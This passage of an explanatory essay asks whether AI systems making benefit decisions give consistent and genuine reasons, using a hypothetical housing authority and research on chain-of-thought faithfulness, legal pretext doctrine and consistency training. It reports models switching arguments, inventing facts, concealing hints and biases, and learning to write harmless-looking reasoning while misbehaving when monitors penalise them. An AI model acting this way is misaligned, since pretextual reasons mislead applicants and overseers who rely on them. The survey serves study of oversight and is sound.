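The authority also can't assume that a newer model will be more consistent. GPT-5.2 was more consistent than GPT-4o when the order of evidence changed, but Hu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on fairness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all of their models that appear in these studies, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the exact rates are out of date. Replacing a model can also make decisions inconsistent. If the authority switched models between Ana's application and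 Ben's, the two applicants would be like defendants before different magistrates in Houston, even if each model decided the same file the same way every time.

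## Do AI systems give the same reasons in like cases?

Studies of outcomes cannot detect conflicts like the one between Ana's letter and Ben's. That requires comparing the reasons, which few researchers have done with legal decisions. The best evidence comes from simpler questions about geography, films and moral dilemmas, and from experiments on whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its next answer.

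### Asking the same question backwards

Suppose a model is asked whether a river lies south of a salt flat, and then whether the salt flat lies south of the river. These are like cases because the same fact settles both questions. If one does lie south of the other, a model that answers No to both has made a mistake. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions about places, films, books and people for *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 16 models to reason step by step and collected ten answers to each question.

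Any model that is guessing will sometimes contradict itself. To separate guesswork from a systematic pattern, the researchers flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, for example ten times out of ten on one and five out of ten on the other.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as those asking which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards Yes or towards No by at least 5 percentage points.
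- On the question it did worse on, the correct answer went against that leaning.

The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short period of extra reasoning | 0.04% |

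The lowest rate amounts to two pairs and is partly a result of caution. On 27% of the questions, that version of Claude failed at least once to give a clear answer. When the researchers let it reason for much longer, it gave clear answers more often and its rate rose to 0.25%. They estimate that about 2% of their pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which might account for some of the rates below 1% but cannot explain a rate of 7% or 13%.

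### Switched arguments and altered facts

Gemini 2.5 Flash provides one of the clearest examples of inconsistent reasons. The Ajay River is in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24° south. When the researchers asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the same comparison should have led to a Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs, often giving the reason that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

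A lawyer would ask what distinguishes the second question from the first. Distance does not, because the two places are equally far apart in both. If distance was a good objection to the second comparison, it was an equally good objection to the first, but it did not appear in the model's first answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern "switching arguments". DeepSeek R1 did something similar when comparing Carson City in Nevada with a county in New Jersey. It counted Carson City as further north only if the city lay north of the county's northernmost point, but it used the county's main latitude when the question was reversed. Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to the conflict between Ana's letter and Ben's. In some answers it reached Yes using a rule that US postal codes rise from west to east, and in some answers to the reversed question it reached Yes using the opposite rule.

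In the other main pattern, the model applies the same standard but changes the facts it cites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always answered Yes when asked whether the 1999 Indian film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and also when asked the reverse. It dated *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 for the first question and after 1999 for the second. When the researchers asked only when *Puratchikkaaran* came out, its answers ranged from 1987 to 2013, so it evidently had not learned the release date.

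These patterns suggest that the model leans towards an answer first and then finds support for it. The researchers take seriously a rival explanation, that different wording may cause a model to recall different facts and then reason honestly from those facts. They offer two replies. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, typically 18% of those pairs involved a switched argument with no change in the facts, which varying recall cannot explain. They also measured the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason, and from this they could predict about two-thirds of the variation in how often it answered Yes to different types of question. This second reply covers only one model, and it shows that a leaning existed beforehand but not that it caused the answers.

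An altered fact and a switched argument are equally unfair to the applicants, but the housing authority would need a different remedy for each. It can state in the file whether Ben has £4,000 instead of relying on the model's memory, but even with a complete file, the model could still change the standard it applies to that money. Switched arguments, alone or combined with altered facts, appeared in a median of 45% of the flagged pairs.

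Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, and repeating the test on them might reveal little. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that such tests depend on models making mistakes, which become rarer as models improve. A model that knew every latitude would never answer No to both questions, so its rate would be zero. But it could still rank a child above savings in one letter and below them in the next, because the guidance contains no correct ranking.

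### Moral questions within one theory

Moral dilemmas are closer to the authority's decisions, since people can reasonably disagree about the answers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves while reasoning within a single ethical theory. The theories were deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by consequences; and virtue ethics, which judges them by the character they express.

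They wrote four scenarios, including one in which a woman dying with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. They wrote three prompts for each combination of scenario and theory, and gave every prompt to three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B). AI agents and human annotators then translated the responses into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. For example, if S stands for "the authority counts savings" and ○ means "it is obligatory that", then ○S means the authority must count savings and ○¬S means it must not, so a model whose responses translated into both would have contradicted itself.

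Nokhiz and colleagues report contradictions in up to 78% of the response pairs they compared. That figure comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. For the other 11 combinations of scenario and ethical theory, the rate was between 0% and 33%. In total, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or 18%.

Three responses per model are too few to support a firm conclusion about any scenario. If one response conflicts with the other two, two of the three pairs conflict, which gives a rate of 67%. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show whether the change of wording caused a contradiction or the model's answers would have varied anyway.

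The prompts were not quite alike either, because two of them asked about opposite choices. One described the child's lie as a breach of the duty to tell the truth and asked whether this was morally correct. The other asked the same question after describing telling the truth as a failure to protect a vulnerable person.

Some of the contradictions also depend on how strictly one reads the responses. One of Llama's answers made the morality of the lie depend on its motives and consequences, while another called for weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers treated these as inconsistent because the two tests are not identical, but a judge would probably read them as two descriptions of the same test. In a scenario about library funding, Llama called it "morally correct" to support smaller branches but elsewhere accepted that favouring busy branches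 might be justifiable. Those answers conflict only if "morally correct" means that nothing else is acceptable, which is the meaning used in the translation.

Even so, this method is closer to what a lawyer would do with two letters than the reversed questions are. It compares the general claims in each letter, so it can find a conflict even when both applicants got the same decision. With a careful translation, it would catch the passing remark about children in Ben's letter.

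### When the verdict stays the same and the reason changes

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested larger and newer models on 100 moral scenarios. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose one of six labels, such as "utilitarian", for the ethical theory behind it. Madur collected three answers with extra reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting, and three with it switched on, then compared the most common answer from each set.

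| Model | Scenarios where the verdict changed | Scenarios where the theory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

All five models changed their theory more often than their verdict. This was also broadly true when Madur repeated a scenario without changing the setting. The verdict then varied on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the theory on 4 to 22. Rewording had little effect on verdicts. Madur wrote ten scenarios in two versions, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of them.

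Part of the gap may come from the format, because a model choosing among six labels has more ways to change its answer than one choosing between two verdicts. A label is also a crude summary of a reason, so Ana's and Ben's letters could carry the same label and still conflict. But the results suggest that an auditor who found stable verdicts could not assume the reasons were stable too.

Reasons can also be too uniform. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations by stage of moral reasoning, on a scale psychologists developed for people. The average scores for six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61, whereas people tend to reason at different stages about different problems. A housing model that wrote about dignity and fairness in every letter would sound consistent, but applicants would not learn how it weighs a child against savings.

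The weight a model gives a rule may also depend on which other rules it is given. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that when AI judges check whether someone has broken any rule in a set, their verdicts on the whole set can conflict with their verdicts on the individual rules. Making a judge go through every rule before giving its overall verdict did not reliably fix this. If the authority added a fifth factor to its guidance, it would therefore be wise to check whether the model still gave the other four the same weight.

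### Predicting the next decision

If a model applies its reasons consistently, those reasons should help people predict what it will do next. Carla assumes this when she reads Ana's letter. Researchers test the assumption with a method called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a case, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the case. The researchers check this prediction, and another made without the explanation, against the model's actual answer.

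Carla's application is a changed version of both Ana's and Ben's, with the eviction notice removed. The two letters imply opposite results for her, so one will mislead its reader whatever the model decides. The method can therefore reveal a conflict that can't be seen in the original outcomes, without translating the letters into logic.

Mayne and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them short profiles from which a model had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. The cases in these pairs usually differed in one or two features, as Carla's differs from Ana's. Five other AI models acted as readers. The researchers measured how much of the readers' error the explanations removed:

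gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, which is good evidence that explanations usually carry some information about what a model will do in similar cases. But the gain varied a lot by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit. It may be nearer the lower figure for decisions that depend on value judgements, such as those about emergency grants.

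Much of the gain remained when the researchers replaced the model's own explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The readers apparently learned mostly what any capable model would have written to defend that answer.

For between 5% and 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one driverless car dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it abandoned that principle and swerved into the men. A court would call an agency's decisions arbitrary if they differed in this way, when the only difference between the cases was one the agency's explanation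 had not mentioned.

A model that lacks repeat consistency is also hard to predict, whatever its reasons. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models many times and estimated that a reader who always knew the most likely answer could have achieved gains of 78% and 91%. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### Human readers and AI readers

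People seem to learn less from explanations than AI readers do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions before and after seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If housing applicants reacted the same way, a letter would make them much more confident about their chances but hardly any better at judging them.

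The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped them when it stated a test that also applied to the next question, but misled them when it included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. One volunteer read an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would classify police work as dangerous. Lawyers learn to avoid this mistake by separating the ratio of a judgment (the reasoning that decides the case) from remarks made in passing, but most applicants have no such training.

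In the same study, strong AI readers improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 30. They could decline to guess, so some of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the AI reader agreed with them only about 60% of the time, which makes it a poor substitute for an applicant.

The kind of explanation also affects how well it helps predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used GPT-5-mini to predict the answers of three small models to questions about a passage of text. Step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written afterwards. Much of the larger gain remained when GPT-5-mini used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers, so the reasoning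 helped partly by explaining the passage rather than the model. But the difference is large enough to suggest that Carla's adviser should ask for the model's working as well as its letters.

Using AI readers creates another problem, because they may ignore the explanation and do the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked AI readers to predict how a model would classify texts, for example whether it would rate a film review as positive. The model had misclassified half of the texts, so a reader who always gave the correct classification would have scored 50%. Without explanations or examples, readers still scored above 70% on several sets of texts, and adding explanations usually made little difference. An AI reader with the authority's guidance might likewise predict Carla's result from the guidance and ignore Ana's letter.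 The explanations helped most when the texts were hard to classify, which suggests testing a housing model on borderline applications.

Some influences on a model's responses are hard to predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' requests, then changed the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's variables. They also gave an AI reader three tools that interpret a model's internal activity, and none made it better at predicting which changes would affect the response.

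### Stating a valid distinction

A decision-maker whose reasons appear to conflict can sometimes reconcile them by distinguishing the cases, as the housing model did in Dev's letter. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested part of this skill in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*. They described invented legal disputes as lists of factors and asked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare a new case with a precedent.

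The easiest task was to list every distinction, which the models did very accurately. A distinction was either a factor that had helped the earlier winner and was now missing, or a new factor that helped the other side, like Dev's refusal of an offer of housing. The hardest task was to find every *significant* distinction, meaning one that nothing else in the new case made up for. For example, Carla, unlike Ben, has no eviction notice. That would matter less if a relative she lived with had told her in writing to leave, because this would also show she was about to lose her home.

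On the hardest task, the models gave a completely correct answer only 11% to 34% of the time. The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra factor made the whole answer wrong, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that a model can find a difference between two cases much more easily than it can tell whether it matters. A model with that weakness could defend almost any inconsistency by citing a difference that sounds relevant.

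None of the experiments tested whether a model can reconcile its own decisions. Zhang and colleagues supplied both cases themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues put each question separately, so they never asked Gemini to reconcile its two answers about the salt flat. Tests of prediction have a related gap, because they would penalise a model that changed its ranking for a good reason and stated the change openly.

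Showing a model two conflicting letters and asking it to explain them would be only a partial remedy, because its explanation would come after both decisions, like the late reasons that American courts disregard. A better experiment would be to give the model Ana's letter before it decides Ben's application, then record whether it follows the letter, distinguishes Ben's case from Ana's, or openly departs from the letter.

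## Can reasons be consistent and still not be the real ones?

When two letters conflict, an overseer knows that something is wrong with at least one of them. But letters that never conflict can still give reasons that had nothing to do with the decisions. A model could give the same acceptable reason in every letter while something else determines who gets a grant.

Suppose forty people with savings apply to the housing authority. None has a child or has refused an offer of housing. Twenty live in postcode NX1, where a landlord is selling several blocks, and each of them has an eviction notice. The other twenty live in NX2 and have no notice. The authority's model gives everyone in NX1 a grant, and the stated reason is that an eviction notice outweighs savings. It refuses everyone in NX2, and the stated reason is that they have savings and nothing that outweighs them. All forty letters fit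 the ranking {a1} < {f1}, so they pass the reason model's test. But the authority's model learned from old files to favour NX1, and it would have made the same decisions if nobody had received a notice.

No one can tell this from the letters, because the notices and the postcode always appear together. If Ines then applied from NX2 with an eviction notice, the model would refuse her, and it would have to contradict twenty earlier letters or give a different reason.

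A postcode can also decide cases without causing a visible contradiction, if one of the factors requires judgement. Suppose a refused offer of housing counts against applicants only if the home was suitable for them. The model could call a small flat suitable for people from NX2 and unsuitable for people from NX1. Every rejection letter would give the same reason, that the applicant turned down suitable housing. An auditor who copied the factors from the letters would find the decisions consistent, and would have to look at the flats to see the problem.

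### Influences that the reasons leave out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences of this kind in seven models that decided on job applications, loans and university places. They made two versions of each file that differed in one feature, then counted how often the decision changed in each direction. If the feature had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. They called an influence unverbalized if the difference between the two counts was statistically significant and the model's step-by-step reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

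Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The applicant's debts were the same share of income in both, but the model treated them as decisive in the rejection and as outweighed by a good credit record in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. A similar bias would be worrying in a scheme for people in a housing emergency.

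The researchers ran each version once, so any single reversal could be chance. The evidence is the imbalance over thousands of pairs. Some edits may have changed more than the intended feature, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate features for this reason. The effects are also much smaller than the postcode's effect in NX1. They suggest that uncited features change a few decisions in every hundred, not that the stated reasons usually have no influence.

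*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful rationale. The table applies them to Ben's letter.

| Condition | What it requires of Ben's letter |
|---|---|
| Causal relevance | The eviction notice made a difference to the result. |
| Causal dependence | The model reached the decision through this reasoning and did not add the reasoning to a decision it had already made. |
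| Completeness | The letter leaves out nothing that was decisive. |
| Soundness | The reasoning follows the guidance and is logically valid. |

They treat soundness less strictly, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately. The letters to NX1 are sound but fail the other three conditions.

Much of the evidence that Barez and colleagues collect comes from experiments in which researchers add a suggested answer to a question and see whether the model adopts it and admits doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", a model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit. Other researchers have argued that such tests overstate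 the problem, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are now old. But many people still rely on written reasoning to explain how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025 built a method or safety argument on the assumption that this explanation was accurate.

### Where the reasons are least reliable

Faithfulness varies from case to case. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured it separately for each reasoning step and for the final answer. The step to the answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of that answer. The correlation between certainty and faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and question sets, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. If the same is true of grants, the letters will be least reliable in close cases, where the guidance leaves the result open and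 applicants have the most reason to ask what decided it.

The same study found no consistent link between faithfulness and whether the answer was correct. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did find a link. Two experts judged over 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models, and called the reasoning unfaithful for 23% of correct answers (185 of 790) and 52% of wrong ones (204 of 393). The difference may come from how the experts judged. Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps, and a poor argument probably shows more of these. They would have found no such signs in the letters to NX1.

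### Using written reasoning to monitor a model

Defenders of written reasoning reply that it can be useful without being complete. A monitor who wants to know whether postcodes affect grants needs only occasional mentions of them. If the model's written reasoning mentioned the postcode in one in ten cases, a monitor who read 30 cases would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.9³⁰). Barez and colleagues accept this use and cite research in which written reasoning exposed models that were cheating on their training tasks.

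This helps the authority more than it helps Ben. A mention of his postcode would be good evidence that something was wrong, but he could conclude very little from its absence.

Written reasoning also reveals more about how a model reached its answer on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that a model often keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A model has to write out a long proof to get it right, but it can probably weigh four factors without writing anything. Its written reasoning may therefore reveal less about a grant decision than about a proof.

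Developers can also destroy this source of evidence. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, it can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and keep misbehaving, as happened in another experiment that Barez and colleagues describe. An authority that found postcodes in the model's reasoning should remove their influence on decisions, not train the model to stop mentioning them.

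### Pretext

Courts have a similar problem when an official gives a pretext, which is an acceptable reason that was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Commerce Secretary said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Court accepted that the evidence could support adding the question. But official records showed that the Secretary had wanted it from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that his reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back. The Court had no series of like cases to compare, so it relied on the record of how the decision was made.

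Courts rarely go this far, and they normally refuse to question officials about their private thinking. In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Arvind Salem discusses the Environmental Protection Agency, which is not allowed to consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. Nobody can be certain that its officials never do, so courts check whether the agency followed a proper procedure, as a substitute for knowing what its officials were thinking.

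Salem thinks this substitute suits AI less well. Courts accept it for people because government cannot do without human judgement, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. Oaths, whistleblower protections, and transparency laws that can expose a false account also encourage officials to be truthful, but none of these safeguards applies to a model. The agency may also have bought the model from a company that keeps the training data secret, so the agency's staff cannot tell whether the model relies on something the law forbids.

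The safeguards still cover the people who use the model. An officer who knew that postcodes were deciding grants could report it, and someone could obtain the authority's test results through a transparency request. Salem's argument is strongest where no officer knows, because there is nobody to report the problem and no document to request. But the authority can, within minutes, have the model decide the same case again with one fact changed. A court cannot do this with an official, so the authority has less excuse than a court for looking only at procedure.

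### Reasons without a reasoner

The American law professor Frank Pasquale has a different objection, which would apply even if the letters were faithful. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), an article for an Australian law blog, he argues that many official decisions need both a person who has thought about the case and a text that justifies the result.

He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that a group of First Nations women considered sacred. The law required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he had read only a summary, and the judges held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett said the minister could get help finding out what the documents contained, but had to apply "his own mind" to the issues and decide for himself how much the documents were worth. If a human assistant's summary was not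 enough, a minister could hardly satisfy the same duty by signing a model's analysis.

*Tickner* interpreted one statute that gave a duty to one minister, so it does not show that every grant officer has to read every file. Pasquale also makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as fishing licences, if people can appeal to a human, but emergency grants are neither simple nor low-stakes.

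Human officials might not give their real reasons either, since they can invent pretexts and may not know what influenced them. But an officer who had weighed Ben's case could correct the draft letter against their own reasons, like the Rotterdam judges. Pasquale admits that courts would struggle to distinguish this officer from one who only approves drafts, because both would have signed the same letter.

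### Training a model to be consistent

Developers usually train a model by scoring each answer separately, so the training cannot penalise a conflict between Ana's letter and Ben's. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring related answers together. In one version, training maximises

L + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

x₁ and x₂ are two files, and y₁ and y₂ are the letters the model writes about them. The function φ is 0 if the letters are consistent and −1 if they conflict, and E averages φ over the letters the model might write. If the letters conflict a fifth of the time, the average is −0.2. L scores each letter on its own merits, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Without L, a model could get a perfect score by sending everyone the same vague letter.

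In an early experiment, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler method on GPT-3.5, described in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They collected the model's reasoning on ordinary questions, then added a remark to each question in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to write the same reasoning as before. They did not need to know the right answers. The table shows how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when something in the question pushed it towards that answer. For answer order, the figures show how often the model changed its choice when the researchers swapped two options. The comparison model had extra training on its own answers, without the added remarks.

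| Influence | Before training | Comparison model | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggested answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Average of eight influences not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |
| Answer order (one of the eight) | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Training on one influence weakened most of the others, but it did not reduce the effect of answer order or make answers more stable when the researchers reworded the questions.

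The authority could use this method to stop the model relying on postcodes. It would take a letter the model wrote for a file with no postcode, add various postcodes to the file, and train the model to write the same letter each time. If this worked, postcodes would stop affecting the decisions, which would be an improvement beyond making the letters more consistent. But the authority would first have to suspect that postcodes mattered, or hope that training on other features carried over to them. Chua and colleagues note that the method needs a version of the question without the influence. This makes the effect of answer order difficult to remove, since a list always has some order.

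In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to make their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. A model states a rule about which requests it will refuse, then responds to actual requests, and the training rewards a match. Developers can let the training change the rule, the behaviour or both. When it changed the rules, another model's predictions of refusals based on those rules improved from 36% to 92%. When it changed the behaviour, the failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%. The difference matters to an applicant because a housing model trained to describe its existing behaviour might start to report that it favours NX1, whereas one trained to follow its stated rule might stop favouring it.

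Rewarding agreement only among the letters is riskier, because a model could learn to cite the eviction notice in the same words every time while keeping its preference for NX1. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges the related difficulty that researchers have no supply of fully faithful explanations to train on, so they use ones that are more likely to be judged faithful. Pres and colleagues concede that consistent behaviour or explanations do not guarantee honesty, and that plausible reasons easily persuade people.

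Consistency training can also strengthen a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models various faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. With the main group of methods, cheating on tasks fell in 63% of runs, but sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, fell in only 25%. The cheating took many forms, while the sycophantic answers were much alike. They suggest that consistency training tends to weaken unstable faults and reinforce stable ones. A steady preference for one postcode would be a stable fault. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 percentage points in a raw model but changed little in models already trained to follow instructions, which are the kind an authority would normally use. Even so, an authority should look for hidden influences both before and after consistency training.

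### What consistency can and cannot prove

If a reason correctly and completely describes how a model treats a kind of case, the model will apply it in every such case. An unexplained conflict between letters is therefore evidence that at least one of them describes how the model decides wrongly or incompletely. Consistency is necessary in this sense. An explained departure is not evidence of such an error, because the authority has said what changed.

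A conflict between reasons proves less about a single run. The child may really have decided Ana's case, and the eviction notice Ben's, because random word choices sent the two runs in different directions. Both letters would then be faithful accounts of the model's decisions, but Carla could not predict from either how it will treat her. Mayne and colleagues found that such randomness limits how well readers can predict a model's answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found a similar limit, in that even perfect reasoning could have removed only 64% to 73% of readers' errors.

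Consistency doesn't prove that a reason is the real one, because a false reason can fit every case on record, as it did in NX1. To illustrate how much an overseer can learn from checking the letters, using invented numbers, suppose the overseer starts out thinking a model's reasons are equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful. Suppose also that faithful reasons pass the check 95% of the time, and that unfaithful ones pass 60% of the time because they are well written.

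| Result of the check | Chance that the reasons are faithful | The same chance if unfaithful reasons also pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 61% | 50% |
| Fail | 11% | 50% |

A failure changes the overseer's opinion far more than a pass does. The last column covers the case where training improves the letters without changing what drives the decisions. Almost every model then passes the check, but the check provides no information.

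To find out whether a reason is real, an overseer has to change the file and run the model again. If the eviction notice decided Ben's case, removing it should change the result, and changing his postcode should not. Each version needs several runs to avoid mistaking chance for an effect. Karvonen and colleagues automated investigations of this kind for about $1 to $2 each. Such tests cover only the features that someone thinks to change, so the overseer also needs records of the model's instructions and training, which might suggest other features to test. In NX1, it would be enough to change only the postcode in the twenty successful files and count how many applicants still got a grant.

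## How could an overseer test an AI's reasons for consistency?

Changing the postcodes in the NX1 files tests one suspicion about the housing authority's model. An auditor with no particular suspicion needs a more general procedure to check whether the model's reasons are consistent. In the procedure below, the auditor asks questions like those an American court asks about an agency, but can also search every letter and run the model again.

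| Step | Main choice | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the relevant factors | Whether the list is closed | A factor is missing or counts for the wrong side |
| 2. Log the facts, the outcome and the stated reason | Whether a person or an AI reads the files | Copying the facts from the model's own letter |
| 3. Find or construct like pairs | Real applications or edited copies | The model recognises the copies as tests |
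| 4. Rerun cases to measure chance variation | How many runs per file | Mistaking chance for a real difference, or the reverse |
| 5. Flag conflicts | Whether to compare reasons as well as decisions | Missing a conflict because both applicants got grants |
| 6. Ask for a distinction | Whether to ask the model or an officer | The model invents one |
| 7. Judge the distinction | Who or what judges it | Accepting any difference that sounds relevant |
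| 8. Correct the error or record an explained departure | Which letter to correct | Rewording letters without changing how the model decides |

### Factors and the side they favour

The auditor has to know which side each factor favours, and a mistake about this can make a consistent system look chaotic. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who treated ordinary datasets as case bases. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues wrote a program for this purpose and described it in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a title that van Woerkom (2025) also gave to a longer thesis. The program applies the result model, so it compares facts and outcomes but ignores reasons. It counts a case as inconsistent if some other case required the opposite result, and then calculates:

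consistency percentage = 100 × (1 − inconsistent cases / all cases)

It also picks out landmarks, which are cases whose outcome does not follow from any other case in the set.

The percentage does not measure how many decisions are wrong. Suppose the authority has made 1,000 decisions, including 400 refusals, that would all be consistent if not for one grant. The recipient had savings, no eviction notice and no child, and had refused an offer of housing. No application could be weaker, so under the result model that grant obliges the authority to grant every application. The 400 refusals and the grant itself therefore count as inconsistent, and the percentage is 59.9 instead of 100. An auditor who looked for the landmark behind the conflicts would find that only one letter needs correcting.

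Something similar happened with data about COMPAS, a program used across the United States to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The data record whether 5,873 people in Broward County, Florida, committed another offence within two years. Van Woerkom found these outcomes only 8.1% consistent, with 88 landmarks responsible for the conflicts. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend, and another was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did. The low figure is no criticism of COMPAS, because it measures the consistency of what people did, which doesn't follow precedent, rather than of what the program decided. When van Woerkom kept only age and earlier offences, and replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a short rule, the data became fully consistent.

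COMPAS's own scores did even worse, at 0%. Its developers have said that it uses regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Van Woerkom proves that such a system is always fully consistent if the analyst has all the inputs and knows which way each one counts. The most likely explanation for the 0% is that the public data lack some inputs, such as information about drug problems. Similarly, if the housing auditor left refused offers off the list, Dev's refusal would seem to contradict Ana's grant.

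A factor that favours different sides in different circumstances also causes false alarms. Van Woerkom tested data on an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Every decision followed one fixed rule, yet the program rated the decisions only 48.5% consistent when it used one statistical method to guess whether each factor helped or hurt a claim, and 71.1% with another. The scores were low because living close to the hospital helped if the spouse was an in-patient but hurt if the spouse was an out-patient. After van Woerkom removed the factors with no fixed direction and simplified the rule to match, consistency rose to 100%. At the housing authority, a refused offer could cause the same problem if refusing an unsuitable flat should not count against anyone, so the auditor would need to record suitable and unsuitable offers separately.

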